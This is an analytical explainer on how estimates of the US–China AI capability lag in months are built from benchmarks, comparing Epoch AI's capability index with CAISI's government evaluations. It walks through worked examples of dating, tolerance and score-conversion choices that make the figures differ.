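# How far Chinese AI models lag behind US models, and why the estimates differ

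## What a figure such as "six months behind" measures

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. Analysts usually state the gap between the two countries' best models as the number of months Chinese models are "behind" American ones. Time is a convenient unit because people can plan with it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a related gap as the time defenders of computer networks have to prepare before the newest hacking abilities become available to anyone.

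Published estimates vary widely. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put the US lead at two or three years in May 2024, as Barinka, Hyde and Alba reported in *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok* (2024). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and never less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months in May 2026. A few weeks earlier, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, had called the gap "effectively closed". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent, and in November, Ahmed (2026) gave a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

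Schmidt spoke two years before CAISI and Stanford published, which explains some of this spread. But CAISI and Stanford published within weeks of each other and still disagree by most of a year, because they measured different things.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The frontier is the best-scoring model available at a given date, for the whole world or for one country. Most frontier models from US companies are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner's. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that hold what the model has learned) and run the model on their own machines.

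A score gap is the difference between two models' results on a test or index, in points or per cent. Fortune (2026) gave the AI Index's gap both as 39 points and as 2.7 per cent. A lag is the distance in time between two frontiers. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the US frontier was at the level the best Chinese model has reached now. The forward-looking lag is the time from a particular US model's release until a Chinese model matches it, and it remains a forecast until that happens. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that people who speak of "the gap" typically mean the backward-looking lag.

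### The choices behind a number of months

Converting test results into a lag in months requires six choices: which tests to use, how to combine the results into one measure of capability, which models represent each country, what date to give each model, how to convert a difference in scores into time, and which day or period to report. A careful study states these choices. Schmidt did not state them when he gave his estimate in years on television, but any such estimate assumes an answer to each.

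The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, was about two months behind on the tests its developer reported and about eight months behind on CAISI's own. The kind of task matters even within one field. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well as US models four months older on narrow tasks, but on a long simulated attack against a company network it got only as far as a US model almost seven months older.

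Testers also combine results in different ways. Some average them, using weights they set by hand. The website Arena asks people to vote between two models' answers and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. CAISI and Epoch AI use versions of item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model can do better on one of these measures than on another, so its estimated lag depends on which measure is used.

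An estimator must also choose which model represents each country. For China, it may be the best model of any kind, the best open-weight model, or a single new release that a tester has just examined. For the US, the estimator must decide whether to count a model that only its developer and a few partners can use.

The length of a lag also depends on which date is used for each model. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, but the company didn't launch the model until 7 April. scaling01 uses the launch date, partly because nobody outside the companies knows when their other models became available internally. Using the earlier date would add six weeks to any lag measured from Mythos Preview.

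### Three lags from the same six models

Converting a score into time would be easy if every Chinese model had an older US model with exactly the same score. In practice models arrive in jumps, weeks or months apart, and their scores rarely coincide. scaling01 describes three ways round the problem, and an invented example shows how much depends on which of them the estimator picks. Suppose that three US and three Chinese models have come out, with these scores on some index:

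| Model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US-1 | 1 January, year 1 | 100 |
| China-1 | 1 March, year 1 | 92 |
| US-2 | 1 July, year 1 | 112 |
| China-2 | 1 September, year 1 | 104 |
| US-3 | 1 January, year 2 | 124 |
| China-3 | 1 March, year 2 | 116 |

On 1 March of year 2, the best Chinese model scores 116. No US model has ever scored 116. The best US score was 112 from July to December and has been 124 since January.

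- **Nearest US model below.** This is US-2, from 1 July, so the lag is eight months. That is too long, strictly speaking, because China-3 is better than US-2.
- **Nearest US model above.** This is US-3, from 1 January, so the lag is two months. That is too short, because China-3 is worse than US-3.
- **Fitted lines.** The estimator draws a straight line through each country's models. Both lines climb two points a month, and the US line passed 116 on 1 September, so the lag is six months.

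The two-month and eight-month answers are lower and upper bounds on the lag. They would be the same if China-3 had scored 113 or 123, because they depend only on the release dates of the US models that scored just above and just below it. When US releases are far apart, the range between the bounds is wide.

scaling01 prefers fitted lines, because they treat both countries alike, reflect the longer trend and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. They have a price, which scaling01 concedes: the result depends on the type of line, and a line smooths over a real break in the trend. With few models the lines are also touchy. If China-3 had scored 122 instead of 116, the best-fitting Chinese line would climb two and a half points a month. The lag on 1 March would then be three and a half months, and the two lines would cross in May of year 3. One strong release would have turned a steady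 six-month lag into a forecast that China takes the lead fourteen months later.

A common quick way to estimate the lag in months is to divide the gap in scores by the rate at which frontier scores are rising, so the rate matters as much as the gap. Epoch AI found that frontier scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability had gained only 6 points a year. A gap of seven ECI points is therefore a lag of six months at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one.

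The shortcut can also disagree with the release dates. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also put the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both figures can be correct because a new closed model often beats the best open one by several points, which makes the score gap large from the first day of the lag.

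### Looking forward from the same data

US-3 came out on 1 January with a score of 124. If Chinese progress continues along its line, a Chinese model will reach 124 on 1 July, so the forward-looking lag is six months. The backward-looking lag from the fitted lines is also six months, but only because the lines are parallel. If Chinese progress instead slows to one point a month after March, a Chinese model will not reach 124 until November, ten months after US-3. The backward-looking lag on 1 March is still six months, because it depends only on what has already happened.

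A past lag of six months does not show how long US companies could pause before Chinese ones caught up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if US companies did slow down. They say Chinese capabilities come partly from domestic chips, talent and data, and partly from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one). If the US contribution is large, slower US progress would slow Chinese developers too, and past lags would be a poor guide to how quickly they could catch up.

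### Why the lag grows between releases and drops overnight

The lag also depends on the date of measurement. In the invented example, the best Chinese model from September to February is China-2, with a score of 104. The nearest US model above it is US-2, released on 1 July, so China-2 is two months behind on its release day. Chinese developers then release nothing for half a year, so the lag grows by a day every day and reaches almost eight months on 28 February. When China-3 comes out on 1 March, the lag falls back to two months.

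| Day | Score gap | Lag from nearest US model above | Lag from nearest US model below | Lag from fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, year 1 | 8 points | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1 December, year 1 | 8 points | 5 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1 January, year 2 | 20 points | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 28 February, year 2 | 20 points | almost 8 months | almost 14 months | 6 months |
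| 1 March, year 2 | 8 points | 2 months | 8 months | 6 months |

On a chart, this lag rises steadily and then drops suddenly. The score gap jumps on different days. It rises from 8 to 20 points on 1 January, when US-3 comes out, while the lag grows no more that day than it did the day before. A journalist could correctly report a lag of "almost eight months" on 28 February and "two months" on 1 March, although neither country had changed its pace. Only the fitted lines give the same figure throughout, and using them means assuming that Chinese developers keep improving their models between releases.

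Real estimates can fall just as abruptly. Until July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, US AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios declared the American lead "gone". Under the saw pattern, some drop is expected on the day of such a release. It is hard to know at the time whether the trend has changed as well, and scaling01 left open, until later Chinese releases, whether Kimi K3 was a break in the trend or an outlier.

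An average over a long period barely changes on the day any one model is released. For every day since 2023, Epoch AI calculates how long it had been since the US frontier passed the best Chinese score, and it reports the mean. In the example, the same method gives an average lag of five months for the half-year from September to March. A long average also includes old lags. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, which they did in May 2024, and that lag still raises Epoch AI's mean.

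## Epoch AI: months computed from pooled benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated its average lag of seven months in two steps. It first combined each model's benchmark results into a single capability score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Then it compared the dates on which US and Chinese models reached similar scores. Release dates do not affect the scores, so all the assumptions about time are in the second step.

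### How different tests end up on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models for only a few years, because every model scores close to zero at first and every good model scores close to 100 per cent later. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks, so two models may have few or no results in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale, using a method close to item response theory.

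Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them to the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the slope's effect: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

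| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply if their capabilities are near 145, but models far above that level all score near 100 per cent, and models far below it all score near zero. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

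The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its benchmark score, so two models can be compared even if they share no tests. Suppose model A has been tested only on WeirdML and scored 39 per cent, while model B has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72 per cent. The formula puts A at about 140 and B at about 150, so B is about ten points more capable. This works only if other models have been tested on both benchmarks, because their results show how hard WeirdML is compared with ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* lists such comparisons among the index's main advantages.

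A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the scores in the database. A benchmark's estimated difficulty goes up if capable models do badly on it, and a model's estimated capability goes up if it does well on difficult benchmarks. One result is a weak basis for a score, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

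The scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, because only the difference between C and D matters. Epoch AI therefore assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. All other scores are relative to those two.

A ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale, but it is hard to interpret by itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* relates points to the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, seven months is about eight points. If the old relation still holds, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

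### From scores to months

With the scores in hand, Epoch AI calculates the US-China lag as follows:

1. For each country, it lists the models that had the country's highest score when they came out.
2. It drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and China's Baichuan1-7B. The index starts in January 2023, and these two were probably not the best models of their time.
3. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and looks for the last time that the leading US model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
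4. The time since then is that day's lag. The published average is the mean over all days for which both countries have a score.

The lag, calculated for each day, averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024.

GPT-4's unusual lead explains that episode as much as any Chinese weakness does. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. In its September 2026 scores, the first model to pass GPT-4 is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from the end of February 2024, which scores only a third of a point higher. OpenAI's American rivals took almost a year to pass GPT-4, and Chinese developers took two or three months longer.

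### The calculation for 11 December 2025

The best Chinese score on 11 December 2025 was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. With a tolerance of one point, a US model counts as better only if it scored above 146.28. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first to do so, with 146.76. The lag is therefore the time from 16 April to 11 December, just under eight months.

Dividing the lead in points by the yearly pace of progress gives much the same answer. The best US model that day, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.99 points. Its lead of 8.7 points, at 14 points a year, comes to seven and a half months.

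But the rule does not reproduce every published figure. When Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, with 145.26 points, on 25 July 2025, o3 had been out for 100 days. The lag should therefore have been a little over three months, but Epoch AI gives four months as the minimum. It may have counted from the release of the last US record-holder that the Chinese model had matched, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro released about four months earlier, in late March 2025. This method generally gives longer lags, but on 11 December the lag is about eight months either way, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came out only weeks apart.

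### Changing one choice at a time

Qwen3-Max trailed o3 by 1.48 points. With a tolerance of 1.5 points instead of one, the two would have counted as equal, and the lag would have been measured from the release of the next better US model. If o3-pro, released on 10 June, had about the score that Epoch AI later gave it (147.51), the lag would have been six months. Without o3-pro, the next better model was xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, and the lag would have been five months. The extra half point of tolerance would have shortened the lag by two or three months because the US releases were that far apart.

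The date used for o3 matters more. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Epoch AI uses the release date, which is the natural choice for measuring when customers could use a level of capability. The announcement date may be better for measuring when US developers reached that level, and counting from it makes the lag on 11 December 2025 almost 12 months.

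The scores themselves also change, because the program fits all models together and, as Epoch AI explains, new results for some models can shift the scores of others. By September 2026, Qwen3-Max had dropped from 145.28 to 143.82, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, had risen from 144.60 to 146.47. With the new scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 was China's best model on 11 December. It comes within one point of o3 but misses that margin for o3-pro by 0.04 points, so the lag for that day falls from eight months to six.

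| Lag on 11 December 2025 | First US model that counts as better | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of December 2025, tolerance of 1 point | o3, released 16 April 2025 | 8 months |
| Same, tolerance of 1.5 points | o3-pro (10 June) or Grok 4 (9 July) | 6 or 5 months |
| Same as the first row, o3 dated by its announcement | o3, announced 20 December 2024 | almost 12 months |
| Scores of September 2026, tolerance of 1 point | o3-pro, released 10 June 2025 | 6 months |
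| Same, tolerance of 1.5 points | GPT-5, released 7 August 2025 | 4 months |

All five rows use the same index and describe the same day, yet the longest lag is almost three times the shortest. A figure for a single day is therefore accurate to within a few months at best.

### The margin of error, in months

Epoch AI publishes an interval around each score that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. For Qwen3-Max in December 2025, the interval ran from 139.81 to 153.20. That range is 13.4 points wide, equivalent to more than eleven months of progress at 14 points a year.

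At the top of the interval, Qwen3-Max would have been level with Gemini 3 Pro. At the bottom, it would have been barely better than DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. OpenAI had passed that level a year earlier, with o1 in December 2024.

The uncertainty about China as a whole was smaller because four other Chinese models scored within 0.7 points of Qwen3-Max. If Qwen3-Max was much weaker than its score suggested, one of them was China's best model, and the lag would hardly change. But the lag would shrink a great deal if Qwen3-Max was much stronger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.05, with an interval of only 4.2 points, or less than four months.

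A leader's score is also harder to trust when its interval is wide. When several models have similar scores, the one on top is often there partly by luck, and its score is more likely to be too high than too low. Qwen3-Max's later fall fits that pattern. US leaders benefit from luck too, so luck can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between two models, so readers no longer have to guess from overlapping intervals. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable than Claude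 Fable 5.1. The same calculation for the best Chinese model and a series of older US models would show how probable each lag is, which a single number of months cannot show.

The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but one point can decide whether two models count as equal, as the December example shows. The new method is also sensitive to how perfect scores are recorded, as Tim H pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). The statistical model does not allow a perfect score, so Epoch AI records 100 per cent as 99.9. By the formula, an expected score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI requires a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent requires only 22. The choice of cut-off probably matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

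### Which period the average covers

Chinese developers took a long time to produce a rival to GPT-4, which raises any average lag calculated from 2023 onward. An average for 2026 alone excludes that delay.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the scores Epoch AI published for 1 September 2026, which cover all the years since 2023 on one scale. The figures below apply the written rule, with its one-point tolerance, to these scores. On this basis, a Chinese model first came within a point of GPT-4 on 7 June 2024, a month later than in Epoch AI's original calculation.

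| Period | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 to the end of 2025 | 5.8 months |
| 7 June 2024 to the end of 2025 | 3.9 months |
| January to August 2026 | 6.0 months |
| Mid-2023 to August 2026 | 5.9 months |

The first figure is about a month below the published seven. The revised scores may explain the difference, or Epoch AI may have used the other counting method described above. Once Chinese developers had caught up with GPT-4, they stayed about four months behind until the end of 2025, and in 2026 the lag grew to six. The average since 2023 barely changed, because the lag behind GPT-4 had kept it high all along.

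The lag still increases if it is measured from the last US model that China had matched. By that measure, it averaged six months from September 2024 to the end of 2025 and a little over seven in 2026. Several of the US records in 2026 belong to OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which cost much more to run than the standard ones. Excluding the "Pro" versions changes the averages, but they still rise, from 3.7 months between June 2024 and the end of 2025 to five months in 2026.

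### Chinese models in autumn 2026

The average of seven months, with data up to December 2025, remains Epoch AI's latest for the two countries. Its four months for 2026 is not an update, since it compares open-weight models with closed ones. The individual scores are more recent. These are the strongest recent models from four Chinese developers in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
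|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

The US leader on that day was Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points, five more than Kimi K3. The first US model to beat Kimi K3 by more than a point was GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, so the lag on 1 September was just under six months.

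US scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues report at 174. If Kimi K3 had still been China's best model two days later, the score gap would have been about 17 points, or more than 14 months at 14 points a year. Counting from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro would have given a lag of only eight months. The two methods agreed well in December 2025, but they diverge when the US frontier moves much faster than the assumed 14 points a year.

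Both figures are upper limits, because Chinese developers had kept improving their models, and a better Chinese score can only shorten the lag. By late October Moonshot AI already had a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked first among open-weight models.

### Uneven skills

A single score treats capability as one quantity, although models are better at some things than at others. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared the overall index with versions for individual fields. At that point Astra had 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering.

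The field scores use the same scale as the general score. A score of 170 in mathematics means that Astra's mathematics results are those expected of a model that scores 170 overall. Its mathematics and software engineering scores differ by six points, or about five months at the general rate of progress. The gap between two skills of a single American model can therefore be almost as large as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

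Epoch AI's seven months can therefore be a fair average without being right for any particular skill. If Chinese developers concentrate on coding, their lag there may be shorter than average, and longer elsewhere. The problem is worst for very specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own field.

The field versions are useful for narrower questions, but they rest on fewer results. Epoch AI calculates a field score for a model with at least two usable benchmarks in that field, while the general index requires at least four. Converting a field score into months also requires the pace of progress in that field, which may differ from 14 points a year.

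### Missing and selective scores

In December 2025, two Chinese models from Z.ai, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, appeared in Epoch AI's table without an ECI score. A missing score makes the estimated lag too long if the model is China's best, and too short if it is America's best. The missing scores did not distort the lag in this case, since GLM-4.6 later received 141.3 points, well below the Chinese models already in the table.

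The risk is greatest in the first weeks after a release, when a new model may have only the results its developer chose to publish, and developers have an obvious reason to choose flattering ones. Epoch AI concedes that an index built only on such results could be biased, so it also runs benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because older models in particular still depend on their developers' reports.

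Even honest results may not be strictly comparable, because testers give models different amounts of time to reason and different tools. The formula counts the resulting differences in scores as capability or noise. Epoch AI lists a better way of making scores comparable among its future improvements, and calls its method "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks.

### Training for the test

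The most serious objection for the US-China comparison is that developers can prepare their models for public benchmarks. They may train on similar tasks, or on the test questions themselves if these have leaked into the training data. A model then scores higher on the benchmark than on comparable work elsewhere. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and says the gap between open and closed models could therefore be larger than its index shows. The lag would not change much if all developers did it equally. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, the same warning applies to the Chinese lag. For each point by which public benchmarks overstate Chinese models relative to American ones, the lag appears almost a month shorter than it is.

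Measuring the size of the effect requires tests that developers have not seen. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it rests on private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from three points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

We would expect a fourfold increase if open-weight models had been trained for the old tests, but the increase does not prove that they were. Besides changing the secrecy of the questions, Artificial Analysis removed three benchmarks, added two and revised three others. Much of the new index consists of long tasks in coding, science and office work, and open-weight models may be weaker at those. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same models public and private versions of the same tasks. The figures also cannot be converted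 into extra months, because a point on the new index is not the same size as a point on the old one.

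## US government tests with unpublished tasks

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, compares Chinese and American models partly on unpublished tests, which developers cannot train their models on. It published evaluations of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. It estimated an eight-month lag in its next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026.

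### Nine tests in five domains

CAISI reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks, which it grouped into five domains. Two of the nine used unpublished tasks. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rebuild a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a "semi-private" set that a few outside parties may have seen.

The other seven benchmarks are public. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. The rest consist of science questions and problems based on school mathematics competitions.

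The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model, Opus 4.6 was an Anthropic model from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 mini was a small, cheap OpenAI model that CAISI used to compare costs.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
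| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

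DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test. One of these, SMT 2025, has only 58 problems, so three points is less than two problems. On GPQA-Diamond the gap was six points. But DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, 34 on PortBench and 39 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The estimate of how far China is behind depends mostly on how much weight those three tests get.

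### From single tasks to an overall score

CAISI calculates the overall score with the simplest form of item response theory. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but CAISI applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and it has no slope parameter. Statisticians call it a one-parameter model because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty.

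A two-parameter model would also estimate a slope for each task. If AI models solve a task mostly by luck, the two-parameter model gives it a shallow slope and therefore little weight, while a one-parameter model counts it like any other task of the same difficulty. Under the one-parameter model, if two AI models take the same test, the one that solves more tasks gets the higher capability estimate, regardless of which tasks it solves. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well.

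CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Abstract reasoning had only one of the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore carried about as much weight as the three mathematics tests together. A benchmark's influence on the overall score also depends on how often the model solves its tasks. In a one-parameter statistical model, the information that a task gives about an AI model's capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the AI model solves it, and is greatest when p is one half. A task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96 per cent of the time is only about a sixth as informative as one that it solves 44 per cent of the time, so the near-ties in mathematics do little to narrow the gap between the models' overall scores.

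The overall scores work like chess ratings. According to CAISI, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 12.5. Under CAISI's later conversion, in which every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, the same lead multiplies them by about 14. By either rule, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, and about a 60 per cent chance where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance.

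Such a large difference in odds may look much smaller in a benchmark's percentages. Suppose that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 99 per cent chance of solving each task in the easiest third of a benchmark, 50 per cent in the middle third and 1 per cent in the hardest third, for an average score of 50 per cent. Multiplying its odds by 14 on every task would raise the score only to 69 per cent, because it already solves nearly all the easy tasks and would still fail most of the hard ones.

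### How 460 points become eight months

CAISI estimated the lag by looking for an older US model with about the same overall score as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also fitted a straight line through each country's record-setting models and reports that the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

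The statistical margin on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. US scores rose by about 55 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the margin equals about half a month of progress. That is far narrower than Epoch AI's interval for a typical Chinese model, partly because CAISI uses the results of hundreds of individual tasks. But the margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which can change the estimated lag by several months.

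CAISI's earlier results show that DeepSeek V4 Pro's match with GPT-5 is uneven across benchmarks. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent on GPQA, 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, and 92 on both SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it on all four, by three to 11 points. The settings may have changed between the two evaluations. If they did not, DeepSeek V4 Pro must have scored below GPT-5 elsewhere to match it overall, most likely on hacking or on PortBench. The Chinese lag was therefore shorter than eight months on some skills and probably longer on others.

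### Two months on DeepSeek's tests, eight on CAISI's

DeepSeek published its own results for V4 Pro on benchmarks it chose. CAISI found that the model was about as capable on those benchmarks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 roughly three to six months behind the best models, not two. The technical paper compares V4's reasoning and its work as an agent with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were all about half a year old at the time. DeepSeek's upper estimate of six months is only two months less than CAISI's.

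CAISI's chart of the two sets of tests also exaggerates the contrast between them. One half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, and the other shows only benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged. This selection does not affect the eight-month estimate, which uses the whole suite.

The usual explanation for such a contrast is that the developer trained for the public tests, or that their questions leaked into the training data (contamination). Either would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on public tests but not on PortBench. Software allows a rough check because it has one public benchmark and one held-out one. The table below gives scores in per cent and includes models from CAISI's July report.

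| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 75 | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 |

Both Chinese models score far lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, but so does GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with almost the same SWE-Bench score. Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, drops by 26 points. Some US developers may also have tuned their models to public tests. PortBench may also just be harder and separate models with similar scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Because US models' scores drop too, the drop is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained for the test.

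The widest gap of all was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public hacking benchmark. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking came within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but solved 40 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, another public hacking benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5 per cent. In the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the largest gaps were also in software and cybersecurity. Chinese models seem to fall furthest behind on long tasks that require many steps and tools, whether or not the tasks are secret. Developers may leave such tests out of their own reports because their models do badly on them. That is a reason to distrust an estimated lag of two months, even if no test questions leaked into the models' training data.

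### GLM-5.2: six months behind, on different tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, evaluates a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

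It would be easy to conclude that China had gained two months since May. But CAISI had also changed its tests.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | GLM-5.2, 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Five | Four, without abstract reasoning |
| Change to the nine reported benchmarks | – | ExploitBench added, ARC-AGI-2 dropped |
| Held-out benchmarks among the nine | PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 | PortBench |
| Data behind the overall scores | 16 benchmarks, 35 models | 15 benchmarks, 35 models |
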